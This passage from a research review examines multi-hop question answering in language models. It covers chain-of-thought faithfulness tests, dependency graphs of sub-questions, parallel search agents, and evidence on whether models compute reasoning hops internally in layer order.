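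GPT-5.4 chose the right final answer to 49.2% of the full questions when it answered immediately and 70.8% when it reasoned in writing first. To see where the improvement came from, Gu and colleagues grouped the questions by how many of the four steps a model missed. When it missed none, it still got about 40% of the full questions wrong if it answered immediately (the compositionality gap), and written reasoning added 21.9 points. When it missed three steps, written reasoning made almost no difference (−0.7 points). Gu and colleagues call this a "knowledge floor", since reasoning helps a model combine facts but can't supply the ones it lacks.

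Guessing can push the 40% figure up or down. With four options, a model can guess the final answer correctly, which hides some failures to combine the facts. It can also guess a step correctly, which puts a question in the no-misses group even though the model lacked one of the facts. Yu and colleagues' check across several wordings would reduce the second problem.

OmanicBench asks a model each step of a question separately and uses stored answers to check whether it can do each one. It does not grade the chain of thought that the model writes for the full question. The model may solve the full question in some other way, or write a chain that goes wrong at a step it answered correctly when asked separately.

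#### Grading the model's own reasoning

Grading a written chain usually takes human judgement. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* used human readers to check the reasoning that six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote for questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Discarding questions whose text did not contain the answer left 1,080 responses. The readers counted the hops in each response, compared them with the required hops, and noted whether the model had skipped a hop, used a wrong document or gone on to irrelevant ones.

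On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most models took exactly the right hops in about 80% of their responses, and their answers were nearly always right. On MuSiQue, the larger models did so in only 45% to 65% of responses. The most common fault on all three sets was taking too many hops, especially on HotpotQA, where the distractors gave models more to explore.

The paper states that correct answers came almost exclusively from fully correct chains. But it also reports that DeepSeek-R1 answered MuSiQue questions very accurately with a much lower share of fully correct chains, so many of its right answers must have come with flawed ones. A chain can count as flawed even though its argument may be sound, for example when the model solves the question and then reads one more document. Using a language model as the grader would make the method cheaper, but its labels matched people's only 50% to 75% of the time.

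### Did the written steps produce the answer?

A chain of thought can be correct at every step without showing how the model reached its answer. Asked when Radiohead's singer was born, a model might write that the singer is Thom Yorke and that Yorke was born on 7 October 1968, even if it had already derived the date from an association with the band's name learned in training. Human graders would have no reason to mark the answer down, because every step would be right.

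Researchers use "faithful" for two properties of a chain. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) trains models to answer multi-hop questions with a plan, cited documents, reasoning and an answer, and it counts the output as faithful if these parts agree with one another and with the evidence. The Radiohead chain would meet this definition if the documents supported it. Other researchers call a chain faithful only if the model's answer actually depended on it, which readers can't tell from the chain alone.

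Researchers test whether the written chain determines the answer by changing the chain, much as the Behavioral Necessity Rate test changes the supporting text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes replacing the whole chain with an ellipsis, or planting a mistake that implies the opposite answer, and checking whether the model changes its answer. For the Radiohead question, one could change "Thom Yorke" to "Jonny Greenwood", the band's guitarist. If the model still answers with Yorke's birthday, the written name did not determine the answer.

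That result doesn't prove that the chain had no effect on the answer in the original run. The model may have corrected the planted mistake, or later steps may still contain the right information. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) addresses the second possibility by removing every step after the corrupted one. It then measures how much the corrupted step affects the answer and where in the chain the effect is greatest. One of its three tasks is multi-hop logical deduction, but the other two are not multi-hop question answering.

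*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) changes the model instead of the text. The experimenters adjust the model's parameters until it loses the information in one written step, then ask the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful. Erasing a step often changed the answer on StrategyQA and three other question sets, and the paper suggests that planting mistakes in the text may underestimate how faithful chains are.

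The two tests could easily disagree on the StrategyQA question about Aristotle and the laptop. A model might use its knowledge of when the laptop was invented to reach the answer "no" before writing that date in its chain. Changing the written date might not affect the answer, but erasing the fact from the model might. The written step would then accurately report what the model relied on, even though writing it did not produce the answer. Strong erasure can also damage the model's other abilities, so the answer may change for that reason instead.

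*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out two limits of the erasure test. The test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, so it leaves out questions where writing the steps changed the answer, even though the steps are most likely to have mattered there. It also counts a whole chain as faithful if erasing any one step changes the answer, which is weak evidence about the other three steps in a four-hop question.

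A correct answer is not a reliable sign that the reasoning chain behind it can be trusted. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how much models' answers depended on written steps that did not logically support them, and found no consistent relationship between this dependence and whether the answers were correct. Models did tend to be less certain of answers that depended more on such steps, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80.

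A 2026 experiment on HotpotQA shows that the written steps can matter more when the system is built to need them. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, instead of in its text. To test this, Wang compared the effect of corrupting the written steps while keeping the relevant hidden states intact with the effect of disabling those hidden states while keeping the text.

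On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, disabling the hidden states did 4.9 points more harm than corrupting the text. On HotpotQA, where the set-up required a written plan for finding evidence, corrupting the text did more harm, by 1.9 points. Disabling the hidden states still lowered the HotpotQA score by 5.0 points compared with a control, so the answers depended on both. Wang treats HotpotQA as an exception because the plan was compulsory. The result is therefore weak evidence about the ordinary case, in which a model is given all ten paragraphs and can write any chain of reasoning.

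## Concurrent and sequential processing of sub-questions

A model's score doesn't show whether it worked on the parts of a question together or one after another. In *Multi-Task Inference*, Son, Baek and colleagues (2024) argue that neither HotpotQA nor StrategyQA offers a comprehensive way to check intermediate steps or to compare concurrent with sequential processing. They regard the ability to process several pieces of information at once as a key sign of intelligence.

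HotpotQA includes supporting sentences but no sub-questions, and StrategyQA includes sub-questions and evidence but no answers to the sub-questions, so researchers who want to score each step have to write the missing parts themselves.

Whether a claim about concurrent processing is right depends on which of three things "concurrent" means. Two sub-questions may be independent, so a reader can look up both at once. A researcher may put several sub-tasks into one prompt instead of sending them separately. Or a model may compute several hops in parallel inside its network, which researchers can detect only by examining its internal states.

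### Which sub-questions depend on which

A dependency graph shows whether a question's parts are independent. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GAP*, a method for training models that search, use one in which each sub-question is a node. An arrow from A to B means that B needs the answer to A. The fewest rounds of look-ups then follow from the graph:

1. Put every look-up with no incoming arrow in round 1.
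2. Put every other look-up in the earliest round that comes after all the look-ups it depends on.
3. Count the rounds. Look-ups in the same round can run at the same time.

Here are the graphs of two questions from the HotpotQA paper, one a chain question and the other a comparison question:

```
Who sings for Radiohead?  -->  When was that person born?

How many NBA teams did Jordan play for?  --+

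+-->  Which number is larger?
How many NBA teams did Bryant play for?  --+
```

Both questions take two look-ups, but the Radiohead question needs two rounds and the basketball question only one, since comparing the numbers requires no further look-up. Counting hops hides this difference. It also hides it in larger questions, such as these from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue:

| Question | Look-ups | Fewest rounds |
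|---|---|---|
| When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born? | 2 | 2 |
| Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant? | 2 | 1 |
| Which film has the director who was born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*? | 4 | 2 |
| What currency is used where Billy Giles died? | 3 | 3 |

These counts assume that each look-up returns one fact and that the reader knows none of the facts beforehand. The dependency remains in HotpotQA's distractor setting, where a model doesn't search in rounds, because a reader who hasn't identified Yorke doesn't know whose birthday to look for.

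### One average over two kinds of question

Yang and colleagues reported their 2018 baseline's development-set scores separately for chain and comparison questions. Each cell gives exact match and then F1.

| Setting | Chain questions | Comparison questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | 43.41 / 59.09 | 48.55 / 55.05 | 44.44 / 58.28 |
| Full-wiki | 19.76 / 30.42 | 43.87 / 50.70 | 24.68 / 34.36 |

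Overall F1 fell by 24 points between the two settings. It fell by 29 points on chain questions, to about half its earlier value, but by only four on comparison questions. Yang and colleagues point out that a comparison question usually names both entities, which makes their articles easier to find. The baseline also searched only once, using the words of the question. One round of search is enough for a comparison question's graph but not for a chain question's.

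The baseline's 55.05 on comparison questions is hardly better than the near-guessing score of the single-paragraph BERT on comparison questions that need both paragraphs. The baseline's small drop on comparison questions therefore doesn't show that it was good at them. Because the question itself supplies the options, the score of a model that is mostly guessing falls little when the search fails.

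An average score also depends on the mix of questions. HotpotQA labels about 80% of its development set as chain questions. If the two kinds were equally common, the same baseline would score 40.6 F1 in the full-wiki setting instead of 34.4.

The mix of chain and parallel questions varies widely between datasets. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DTKG*, sorted the questions of six datasets into these two types, counting a question as parallel if its parts are independent. They classed 90.8% of questions in MuSiQue as chains, 83.8% in HotpotQA and 84.3% in ComplexWebQuestions, but only 47.5% in Mintaka and 38.2% in QALD-10, two sets of questions about facts in knowledge bases. A system that handles independent look-ups well and chains badly would therefore score much higher on QALD-10 than on MuSiQue.

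These percentages are approximate. The labels appear to come from a language model that Wang and colleagues prompted with rules and examples, and they matched the team's hand labels on about 91.5% of 200 questions. The model also labels questions that need only one fact as parallel. MuSiQue's makers built every question to include at least one step that needs an earlier answer. Most of the 9.2% that the model labeled parallel are therefore probably mistakes.

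HotpotQA's own label also covers questions whose parts a reader can check in either order, such as the one about "The Cobra", so counting by label gives a much higher share of chains than the 42% that Yang and colleagues found by hand.

Some questions need both sequential and concurrent processing. To answer "Compare the birthplaces of the actors in *Inception*", a reader must first find the cast but can then look up all the birthplaces at once. On 100 mixed questions that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, their system answered 58% correctly, compared with 24% for plain chain-of-thought prompting. Their system still sends each question down one of two routes, and they trace 14% of the errors they examined to questions that needed both.

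### Several sub-tasks in one prompt

Son and colleagues built MTI Bench to test whether a model can handle several instructions at once. It has 5,000 items, 200 for each of 25 tasks, and each task combines two or three sub-tasks from existing datasets, such as arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In 13 of the tasks, a later sub-task depends on an earlier one. In the other 12, the sub-tasks share a topic but are independent.

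The study compared two main ways of presenting an item. With one call per sub-task, the model received the first instruction and its text, answered, and then received the second instruction along with its first answer. With a single call, it received everything at once. Both prompts included one worked example, and the model wrote out its reasoning. An item counted as correct only if every sub-task was right.

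| Model | Sub-tasks | One call each | All in one call | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Dependent | 25.8% | 43.2% | 17.4 |
| GPT-4 | Independent | 35.7% | 42.5% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 | Average | 30.8% | 42.9% | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | Dependent | 8.0% | 16.0% | 8.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | Independent | 9.4% | 20.0% | 10.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | Average | 8.7% | 18.0% | 9.3 |

The abstract reports gains of 12.4 points for GPT-4 and 7.3 for Llama-2-70B. These are the single-call scores on dependent sub-tasks alone (43.2% and 16.0%) minus the average scores for separate calls (30.8% and 8.7%). Using the average for single calls too gives gains of 12.1 and 9.3 points, so the abstract slightly overstates GPT-4's gain and understates Llama's.

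Not every model benefited. Tulu-30B, an open-weight model, fell from 6.8% to 3.0% when it got everything in one call, and eight of the 11 models stayed below 10% either way. Answers had to match exactly inside a formatting tag, and Son and colleagues noticed that models often got the format wrong. On translation and summarization tasks, scored instead by overlap with a reference text, GPT-4 did about equally well on the final sub-task with separate calls (0.39) and a single call (0.38).

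#### Why one call helped

Son and colleagues suggest that a model does better on the first sub-task when it can see the next one. To test this, they prompted for each sub-task in a separate call but included the second instruction in the first call. On dependent sub-tasks, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the first sub-task rose from 44.6% to 46.3%, and Tulu-13B's from 15.7% to 25.3%. On independent sub-tasks, GPT-3.5's fell from 36.7% to 36.0%.

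They also read 107 items that GPT-4 solved in one call but not in separate calls. In 25% of them, the model had rejected every option when called separately, and in another 8% it had given several answers. When it could also see the next sub-task, it chose one. The model used information from a later sub-task in only 6% of the items and planned ahead in 3%. The other 58% had no clear pattern. Much of the identifiable benefit thus came from a hint that an answer existed, which has little to do with handling sub-tasks together.

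Handling several sub-tasks in a single call isn't concurrent processing, because the model still writes its reasoning for one sub-task and then for the next, with its earlier text in context. MTI Bench compares one prompt with several, but the model writes sequentially in both conditions. It scores intermediate answers, which HotpotQA and StrategyQA do not, but it doesn't provide the comparison of concurrent and sequential processing that Son and colleagues found missing from those two benchmarks.

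#### Later results on shared and separate prompts

Newer experiments disagree about whether combining questions in one prompt helps. *DialogueReason* (2025) gave QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, up to five independent questions per prompt and found that accuracy fell as the number of questions rose. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found that batching questions made two reasoning models write less reasoning while keeping or modestly improving their accuracy. The studies used different models and questions, and the batch-prompting template asks the model to think for only ten seconds. These differences may explain some of the disagreement. Both studies tested unrelated questions, so they provide little evidence about questions whose parts depend on each other.

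*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) comes closest to testing this comparison on multi-hop questions, with HotpotQA and StrategyQA among its four tasks. In one condition, the model wrote sub-questions and answered them all in the same context. In another, it answered each sub-question in a fresh context, and a final prompt combined the results. Separate contexts gave better accuracy than asking for the answer directly, but a single context gave the best. This agrees with GPT-4's result on MTI Bench and shows that researchers can compare shared and separate prompts on the two datasets that Son and colleagues criticised.

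Dividing the work among several copies of a model doesn't seem to help either. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one model beats a team when both are allowed the same amount of reasoning. In one of its teams, a planner is instructed to split the question into independent subtasks, which other copies solve in parallel. The Radiohead question can't be split that way. The planner can either give one worker the whole question or ask another for the birthday of someone not yet identified. One would therefore expect this design to lose on chain questions, whatever the model's ability.

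Branching questions used to be hard for written reasoning too. Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, tested text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, on science questions whose solutions are trees of inferences. The model answered 78% of the questions correctly when each step followed from the one before, and 56% when the tree branched. None of its written solutions to the branching questions was fully correct. The model is now very old, and the branching trees may have been harder in other ways.

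### Recovering the structure from StrategyQA and HotpotQA

Both datasets contain more information about dependencies than the criticism suggests. In StrategyQA, a program can draw the dependency graph from the numbered references in the stored decomposition. Geva and colleagues give the example "Can the President of Mexico vote in New Mexico primaries?", which has these steps:

1. Find out which citizenship New Mexico's voters must hold.
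2. Find out which citizenship Mexico's president must hold.
3. Check whether #1 and #2 match.

Steps 1 and 2 don't refer to other steps, so a reader can look up both in one round. Step 3 only compares their answers. In the Prius battery question, by contrast, each step after the first depends on the one before it.

The number of rounds can still depend on how the annotator divided the steps. The last step of the battery question is to decide whether a microwave's temperature can reach the melting point of the battery's material. Because this step combines a look-up with a comparison, the question takes four rounds. If the annotator had separated the two, a reader could have looked up the microwave's temperature in round 1 and finished in three rounds.

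With these graphs, researchers can group StrategyQA questions by the minimum number of rounds they need and compare a model's accuracy across the groups. The groups would be small, though. In a group of 100 questions, an accuracy of 66% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, even before any correction for guessing.

MuSiQue also stores the dependencies, so researchers can score a model's plan directly. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce dependency graphs for MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions and for a sample from 2WikiMultiHopQA. A program matched each predicted step to a stored one if the two were similar enough in meaning, then calculated the share of stored steps that the model had recovered. A valid plan that took a different route would lose credit, as with StrategyQA's decompositions.

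A fair comparison of dependent and independent sub-questions must use the same facts for both. "When was Radiohead's singer born?" requires identifying Thom Yorke first, while "Who sings for Radiohead, and when was Thom Yorke born?" needs the same two facts, but they can be looked up independently. HotpotQA and StrategyQA don't pair their questions this way, so a performance gap between HotpotQA's chain and comparison questions may come from differences in topic, answer format or ease of guessing. MTI Bench has the same weakness because its dependent and independent subsets consist of different tasks.

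### Searching for sub-questions in parallel

Since 2025, researchers have used this distinction to train search agents, which are models that send queries to a search engine and read the results before answering. *ParallelSearch* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Who is older, Claude Monet or Camille Pissarro?" An agent that searches for one painter at a time calls the model three times, once for each search and once to answer, while an agent that searches for both at once calls it twice.

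They trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Correct answers and correctly formatted output affected the reward, and so did two terms based on HotpotQA's labels:

- **Splitting.** The agent earns a bonus for splitting a comparison question into several queries, and a smaller bonus for not splitting a chain question.
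- **Rounds.** On a comparison question, the agent loses reward if it uses more or fewer than one round of search. On a chain question, it loses reward if it uses fewer than two.

The target numbers of rounds match the minimums in the dependency graphs. The table compares ParallelSearch with Search-R1, an earlier agent that searches one query at a time, on HotpotQA's development set, which contains 1,487 comparison questions and 5,918 questions labelled as chains. "Instruct" is the version of Qwen2.5 that its developers trained to follow instructions, and "Base" is the version without that training.

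| Agent | Comparison, exact match | Comparison, model calls | Chain, exact match | Chain, model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Instruct | 58.0% | 2.37 | 31.1% | 2.34 |
| ParallelSearch, Instruct | 65.6% | 2.08 | 37.4% | 3.55 |
| Search-R1, Base | 64.1% | 4.00 | 37.9% | 3.99 |
| ParallelSearch, Base | 67.3% | 2.13 | 40.6% | 3.65 |

Search-R1 made the same number of calls on both kinds of question. ParallelSearch made about two on comparison questions, the minimum, and between three and four on chain questions, where the minimum is three. This is good evidence that it learned to tell the two kinds apart. However, it had the labels as a guide in training, and from them it learned to search step by step even on questions like the one about "The Cobra".

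Parallel search explains only part of the improvement in accuracy. On HotpotQA, the Instruct version gained 7.6 points on comparison questions, but it also gained 6.3 on chain questions, where it couldn't have benefited from searching in parallel. The training seems to have made it better at searching in general. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it gained 17.4 points on comparison questions and 1.3 on chain questions, which better fits the explanation that parallel search improved accuracy.

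The paper's headline claim is a 12.7-point accuracy gain on parallel questions with 30.4% fewer model calls, but the two figures cover different sets of models. The accuracy gain is the Instruct version's average over three datasets, while the reduction in calls is averaged over the Instruct and Base versions. The Instruct version alone made about 18% fewer calls, and the Base version made about 39% fewer but gained only 3.4 points.

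Merely telling Search-R1 that it could split a question had mixed effects. The Instruct version split 83% of HotpotQA's comparison questions and gained four points, but made slightly more calls than before. The Base version split only 9% and lost a little accuracy.

GAP trains a smaller Qwen2.5 model to write out the dependency graph before it searches. Wu, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 7,000 example plans written by GPT-4o, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. It averaged 1.78 turns on HotpotQA and 2.03 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 2.27 and 3.05 for Search-R1. If a turn is one round of searches, as in the paper's pseudocode, 1.78 is close to the minimum based on HotpotQA's labels, which is 1.8 if the 80% of questions labelled as chains take two rounds and the other 20% take one. The match may be partly coincidence, because many of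 the questions labelled as chains need only one search.

GAP's accuracy gains were small. It beat the best rival agent by 1.4 points on HotpotQA and 1.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but scored 0.3 points lower on MuSiQue, where nearly all questions are chains. Its larger lead over Search-R1 is hard to interpret. Six of the seven scores that the GAP paper lists for a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 are identical to those that Zhao and colleagues list for a 7-billion-parameter one, so one of the papers has probably mislabelled the model.

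Agents can also learn to search in parallel without being rewarded for it. *CHART* (2026) limits the number of turns (depth) and the number of searches per turn (width), and it rewards only a correct and properly formatted answer. It measures the share of turns with more than one search. A high share doesn't prove that the agent found independent sub-questions, because an agent can also send several wordings of the same query at once. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) presents an agent that plans for subtasks that are only partly independent. The agent starts from a set of subtasks, runs those that are ready in parallel, pools the results and revises the plan.

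Newer benchmarks build the dependencies into their questions. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) constructs each question from a graph of facts that models can't recall from memory. The easiest questions state their sub-goals and have largely independent parts, while the hardest leave the sub-goals implicit, make later searches depend on earlier results, and may ask for several outputs. Because these features change together, a lower score on the harder questions wouldn't show whether the dependencies or the unstated sub-goals caused it.

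## Are the hops computed in order inside a model?

A search agent's queries show the order in which it looked things up. A model that answers from memory without writing out its steps leaves no such record, so researchers have to examine its internal computations to find out whether it takes the hops in order.

### Testing without text or written steps

In the usual test of this latent reasoning, the model gets no passages and has to answer immediately. Researchers often write the question as an unfinished sentence, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", so that the model's next words are its answer. They also ask for each fact separately, since a wrong answer is weak evidence of a reasoning failure if the model never knew who sang "Superstition".

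A model such as Llama 3 8B splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through 32 layers. In each layer, attention updates every token's hidden state with information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP) adds information the model learned in training, including many of its facts. Within this single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If the model identifies Stevie Wonder at layer 20, it can recall his mother only if the layers above that contain the fact. So if a model takes the hops in order, Stevie Wonder should appear in the hidden states at a lower layer than his mother, Lula, and the model's recall of her should depend on having identified him.

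A correct answer doesn't show that a model computed the hops, or that it computed them in order. A model that correctly names Lula as the mother of the singer of "Superstition" may have learned to link the song and Lula directly, without identifying Stevie Wonder. It may also guess a common answer, such as "United States" for any question about a country, or infer the answer from a name, as when asked which country the University of Washington is in.

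### Tracing the bridge entity

In February 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for both steps in three sizes of Llama 2, using 45,595 two-hop prompts built from Wikidata facts. They ran two tests on each prompt:

1. To see whether the model recalls the bridge entity, they changed "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'". They then converted the hidden state at the end of that phrase into next-word probabilities, as the model does at its last layer, and checked whether the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" had risen.
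2. To see whether the model uses the bridge entity, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises this probability. They then checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

Each test would succeed half the time by chance. At the best layer, the recall test succeeded on 71% of prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 70-billion one. The use test succeeded on 64% and 61%, so the larger model was better at identifying the singer but no better at using that information.

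The smallest model passed both tests on 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. But 46% is about what we would expect if the two results were independent (0.71 × 0.64 = 45%), so it adds little evidence that the two steps work together. Results also varied widely by type of question. The 70-billion-parameter model passed both tests more than 64% of the time on 12 of the 52 types.

The tests record only the direction of a change, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. They could also miss real reasoning, because they examine one layer at a time and only the first token of the name. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues add that the route they tested may not be what mainly determines the answer.

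Later that year, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked where in the network each step takes place. One of their examples is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped any question that the model still answered correctly when they left out "Imagine" or "the performer of". For the rest, they used a method called Patchscopes:

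1. Run the model on the question and copy the hidden state of one token at one layer.
2. Give the model an unrelated prompt that lists a few names with descriptions, such as Syria and Samsung, and ends in "x". Replace the hidden state of "x" with the copied one.
3. Let the model continue. If it names John Lennon, count the copied state as encoding him.

The table shows how often this worked on questions the models had answered correctly, and the average layer at which the name first appeared.

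| Model | Layers | Bridge, read at the end of "the performer of Imagine" | Answer, read at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

The bridge appeared at a lower layer than the answer in all six models tested, as expected if models compute the hops in order. This could also explain why a model can know both facts and still fail. It may identify Lennon at so high a layer that the remaining layers don't contain the fact about his wife.

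Biran and colleagues tested this by "back-patching". They copied a hidden state from a higher layer into a lower layer on the same question, which gave the model another pass through layers it had already used. This repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. But they counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some repairs were probably luck. The timing evidence is also mixed, since the bridge appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

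### Questions chosen to exclude shortcuts

Leaving out part of a question catches guesses, but it can miss a direct association that the model uses only when it sees the complete question. In November 2024, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* addressed this by checking the kind of text that models learn from. Its dataset, SOCRATES, was built like this:

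1. Pair facts that are well known separately but that people rarely combine, and leave out pairs where an easier fact gives the same answer. Scarlett Johansson was born in the United States, which also hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of her birth, so a question about the host country fails this test.
2. Search about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections. Drop the question if any document mentions both the starting entity and the answer.
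3. For each model, also drop questions that it answers correctly with the starting entity removed, and those where it writes the bridge entity before the answer.

The Radiohead question would fail step 2, because biographies of Thom Yorke give both the band's name and his date of birth. This step narrowed about 100,000 candidate questions to 7,232.

The researchers tested each of 41 models on the questions whose two facts it knew. GPT-4o answered 7.6% of them correctly when it had to answer at once and 92.8% when it could write out its steps. When answering at once, it got 84.5% right if the bridge entity was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but only 5.7% if it was a year.

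The 7.6% is therefore almost entirely a result about questions whose bridge is a year. By my count of the published question types, 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and 166 have a country. The researchers suspect that models do better with countries because facts about a country appear together more often in training text.

They also found that models scored about three times as high, on average, on questions of the same types chosen without these precautions against shortcuts. In Compositional Celebrities, the dataset Press and colleagues used to describe the compositionality gap, 85% of the questions had a starting entity and an answer that appeared together in at least one document of a public training collection. One shared document doesn't prove that a model learned the link, but GPT-3 may have been worse at combining facts than its 40% gap suggested.

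For OLMo 7B, the researchers had all the training text and could rule out shared sequences directly. The model answered 13 of the 110 usable questions correctly at some point in training, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the two separate facts first. Latent reasoning seems to develop in ordinary training, though rarely in a model of this size.

### Invented facts

Researchers can't search the complete training data of most commercial models. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by teaching models invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 such pairs. For 450 pairs, the training also included the combined question, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243,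 the models saw only the separate facts and were then tested on questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

All four models learned the separate facts and could usually answer the combined question by writing out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance.

Storing the facts in the wrong layers doesn't seem to explain the failure. A model that stores Hay's birthplace at a lower layer than Russ's marriage can't use the two in sequence. But if models stored facts at random layers, about half the pairs would be in a usable order, and the scores were far below half. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama so that the marriages went into layers 0–12 and the birthplaces into layers 12–24, and it still failed.

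The models did score above chance in easier conditions, when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning, because a model that sees Russ and Showing together can learn to link them directly, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge.

Their strongest positive result combined an invented fact with a real one. They taught Llama that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, then asked for details about her favourite language, such as who created it. Without writing out intermediate steps, Llama answered about 20% of these questions correctly on average. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so that is roughly 30% of the questions it could have answered by combining them. No document had connected Hassan-Virtanen with Scala's creator, so the model must have combined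 the two facts.

Balesni and colleagues don't know why models succeed with one invented fact but fail with two. They speculate that a model represents Hay differently as an answer ("Russ is married to Hay") than as the subject of another question ("Where was Hay born?"), which would leave the result of one look-up in the wrong form for the next.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found something similar in an eight-layer model that they trained from scratch on invented symbols. The model learned all the individual facts, along with two-hop questions made from some of them. After long training, it could answer new two-hop questions only if their second fact had been the second hop of a training question. On other questions, it stayed near chance even though its lower layers had identified the bridge correctly. From the individual facts, its upper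 layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output, not to look up a fact about the bridge.

They fixed this by running the same layers twice, so that the layers that find the bridge also look up the next fact. This fix may depend on how the model is trained. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies like these train models to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. When trained on every token, a looped model failed almost every question whose bridge entity hadn't appeared in a two-hop training example. A new design that passes the bridge to the second loop as if it were an input word did better at first, but its accuracy later declined because it got worse at the second hop, even though it could still recall both facts.

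### Newer models and filler text

Later models do much better on latent questions about real facts. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits Greenblatt with showing that the largest models also benefit from meaningless filler text. In January 2026, Greenblatt tested models on chains such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question in some runs. The table shows the share answered correctly with no written reasoning.

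| Model | Filler? | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 60% | 34% |

The much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops, and every model was at or near chance on four. Greenblatt tried to keep the facts in each chain unrelated, and checked that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. However, the questions were not very varied, and many use a number as the bridge.

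Greenblatt couldn't switch off the Gemini model's reasoning, so he wrote the start of its reply and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back. This unusual set-up may have lowered the score. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning the text, which would make the 60% too high.

Greenblatt also compared chains with sums of independent facts, such as an element's atomic number plus the age at which someone died. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of two-fact sums right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7%. When the question instead asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, their scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%. This adds only one step, but the model needs the sum before it can look up the element. Sums were also easier than chains with the same number of facts, although by less than he had expected. This fits the view that dependent sub-questions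 are harder than independent ones when a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning.

#### What the filler does

A model runs through all its layers once for every token, so filler tokens give it more places to compute. Brauer and colleagues tested two open-weight models on two-hop questions, such as one asking for the last letter of the name of Haryana's capital. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%, but it helped only when it came after the question. Qwen 3 480B, also a large model, gained only a little on these questions and nothing on sums.

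They then read the hidden states at the filler tokens. When DeepSeek added two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, one number appeared at the early filler tokens, the other at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When it got the sum wrong, both numbers still appeared but the total did not. Like the failures in the compositionality gap, these errors came from combining the facts, not recalling them.

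Brauer and colleagues also checked whether the model used what it stored at the filler tokens. They took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and replaced the stored information at one question's filler tokens with the other's. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler tokens therefore affect the answer but usually don't determine it alone.

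#### When the facts are in the prompt

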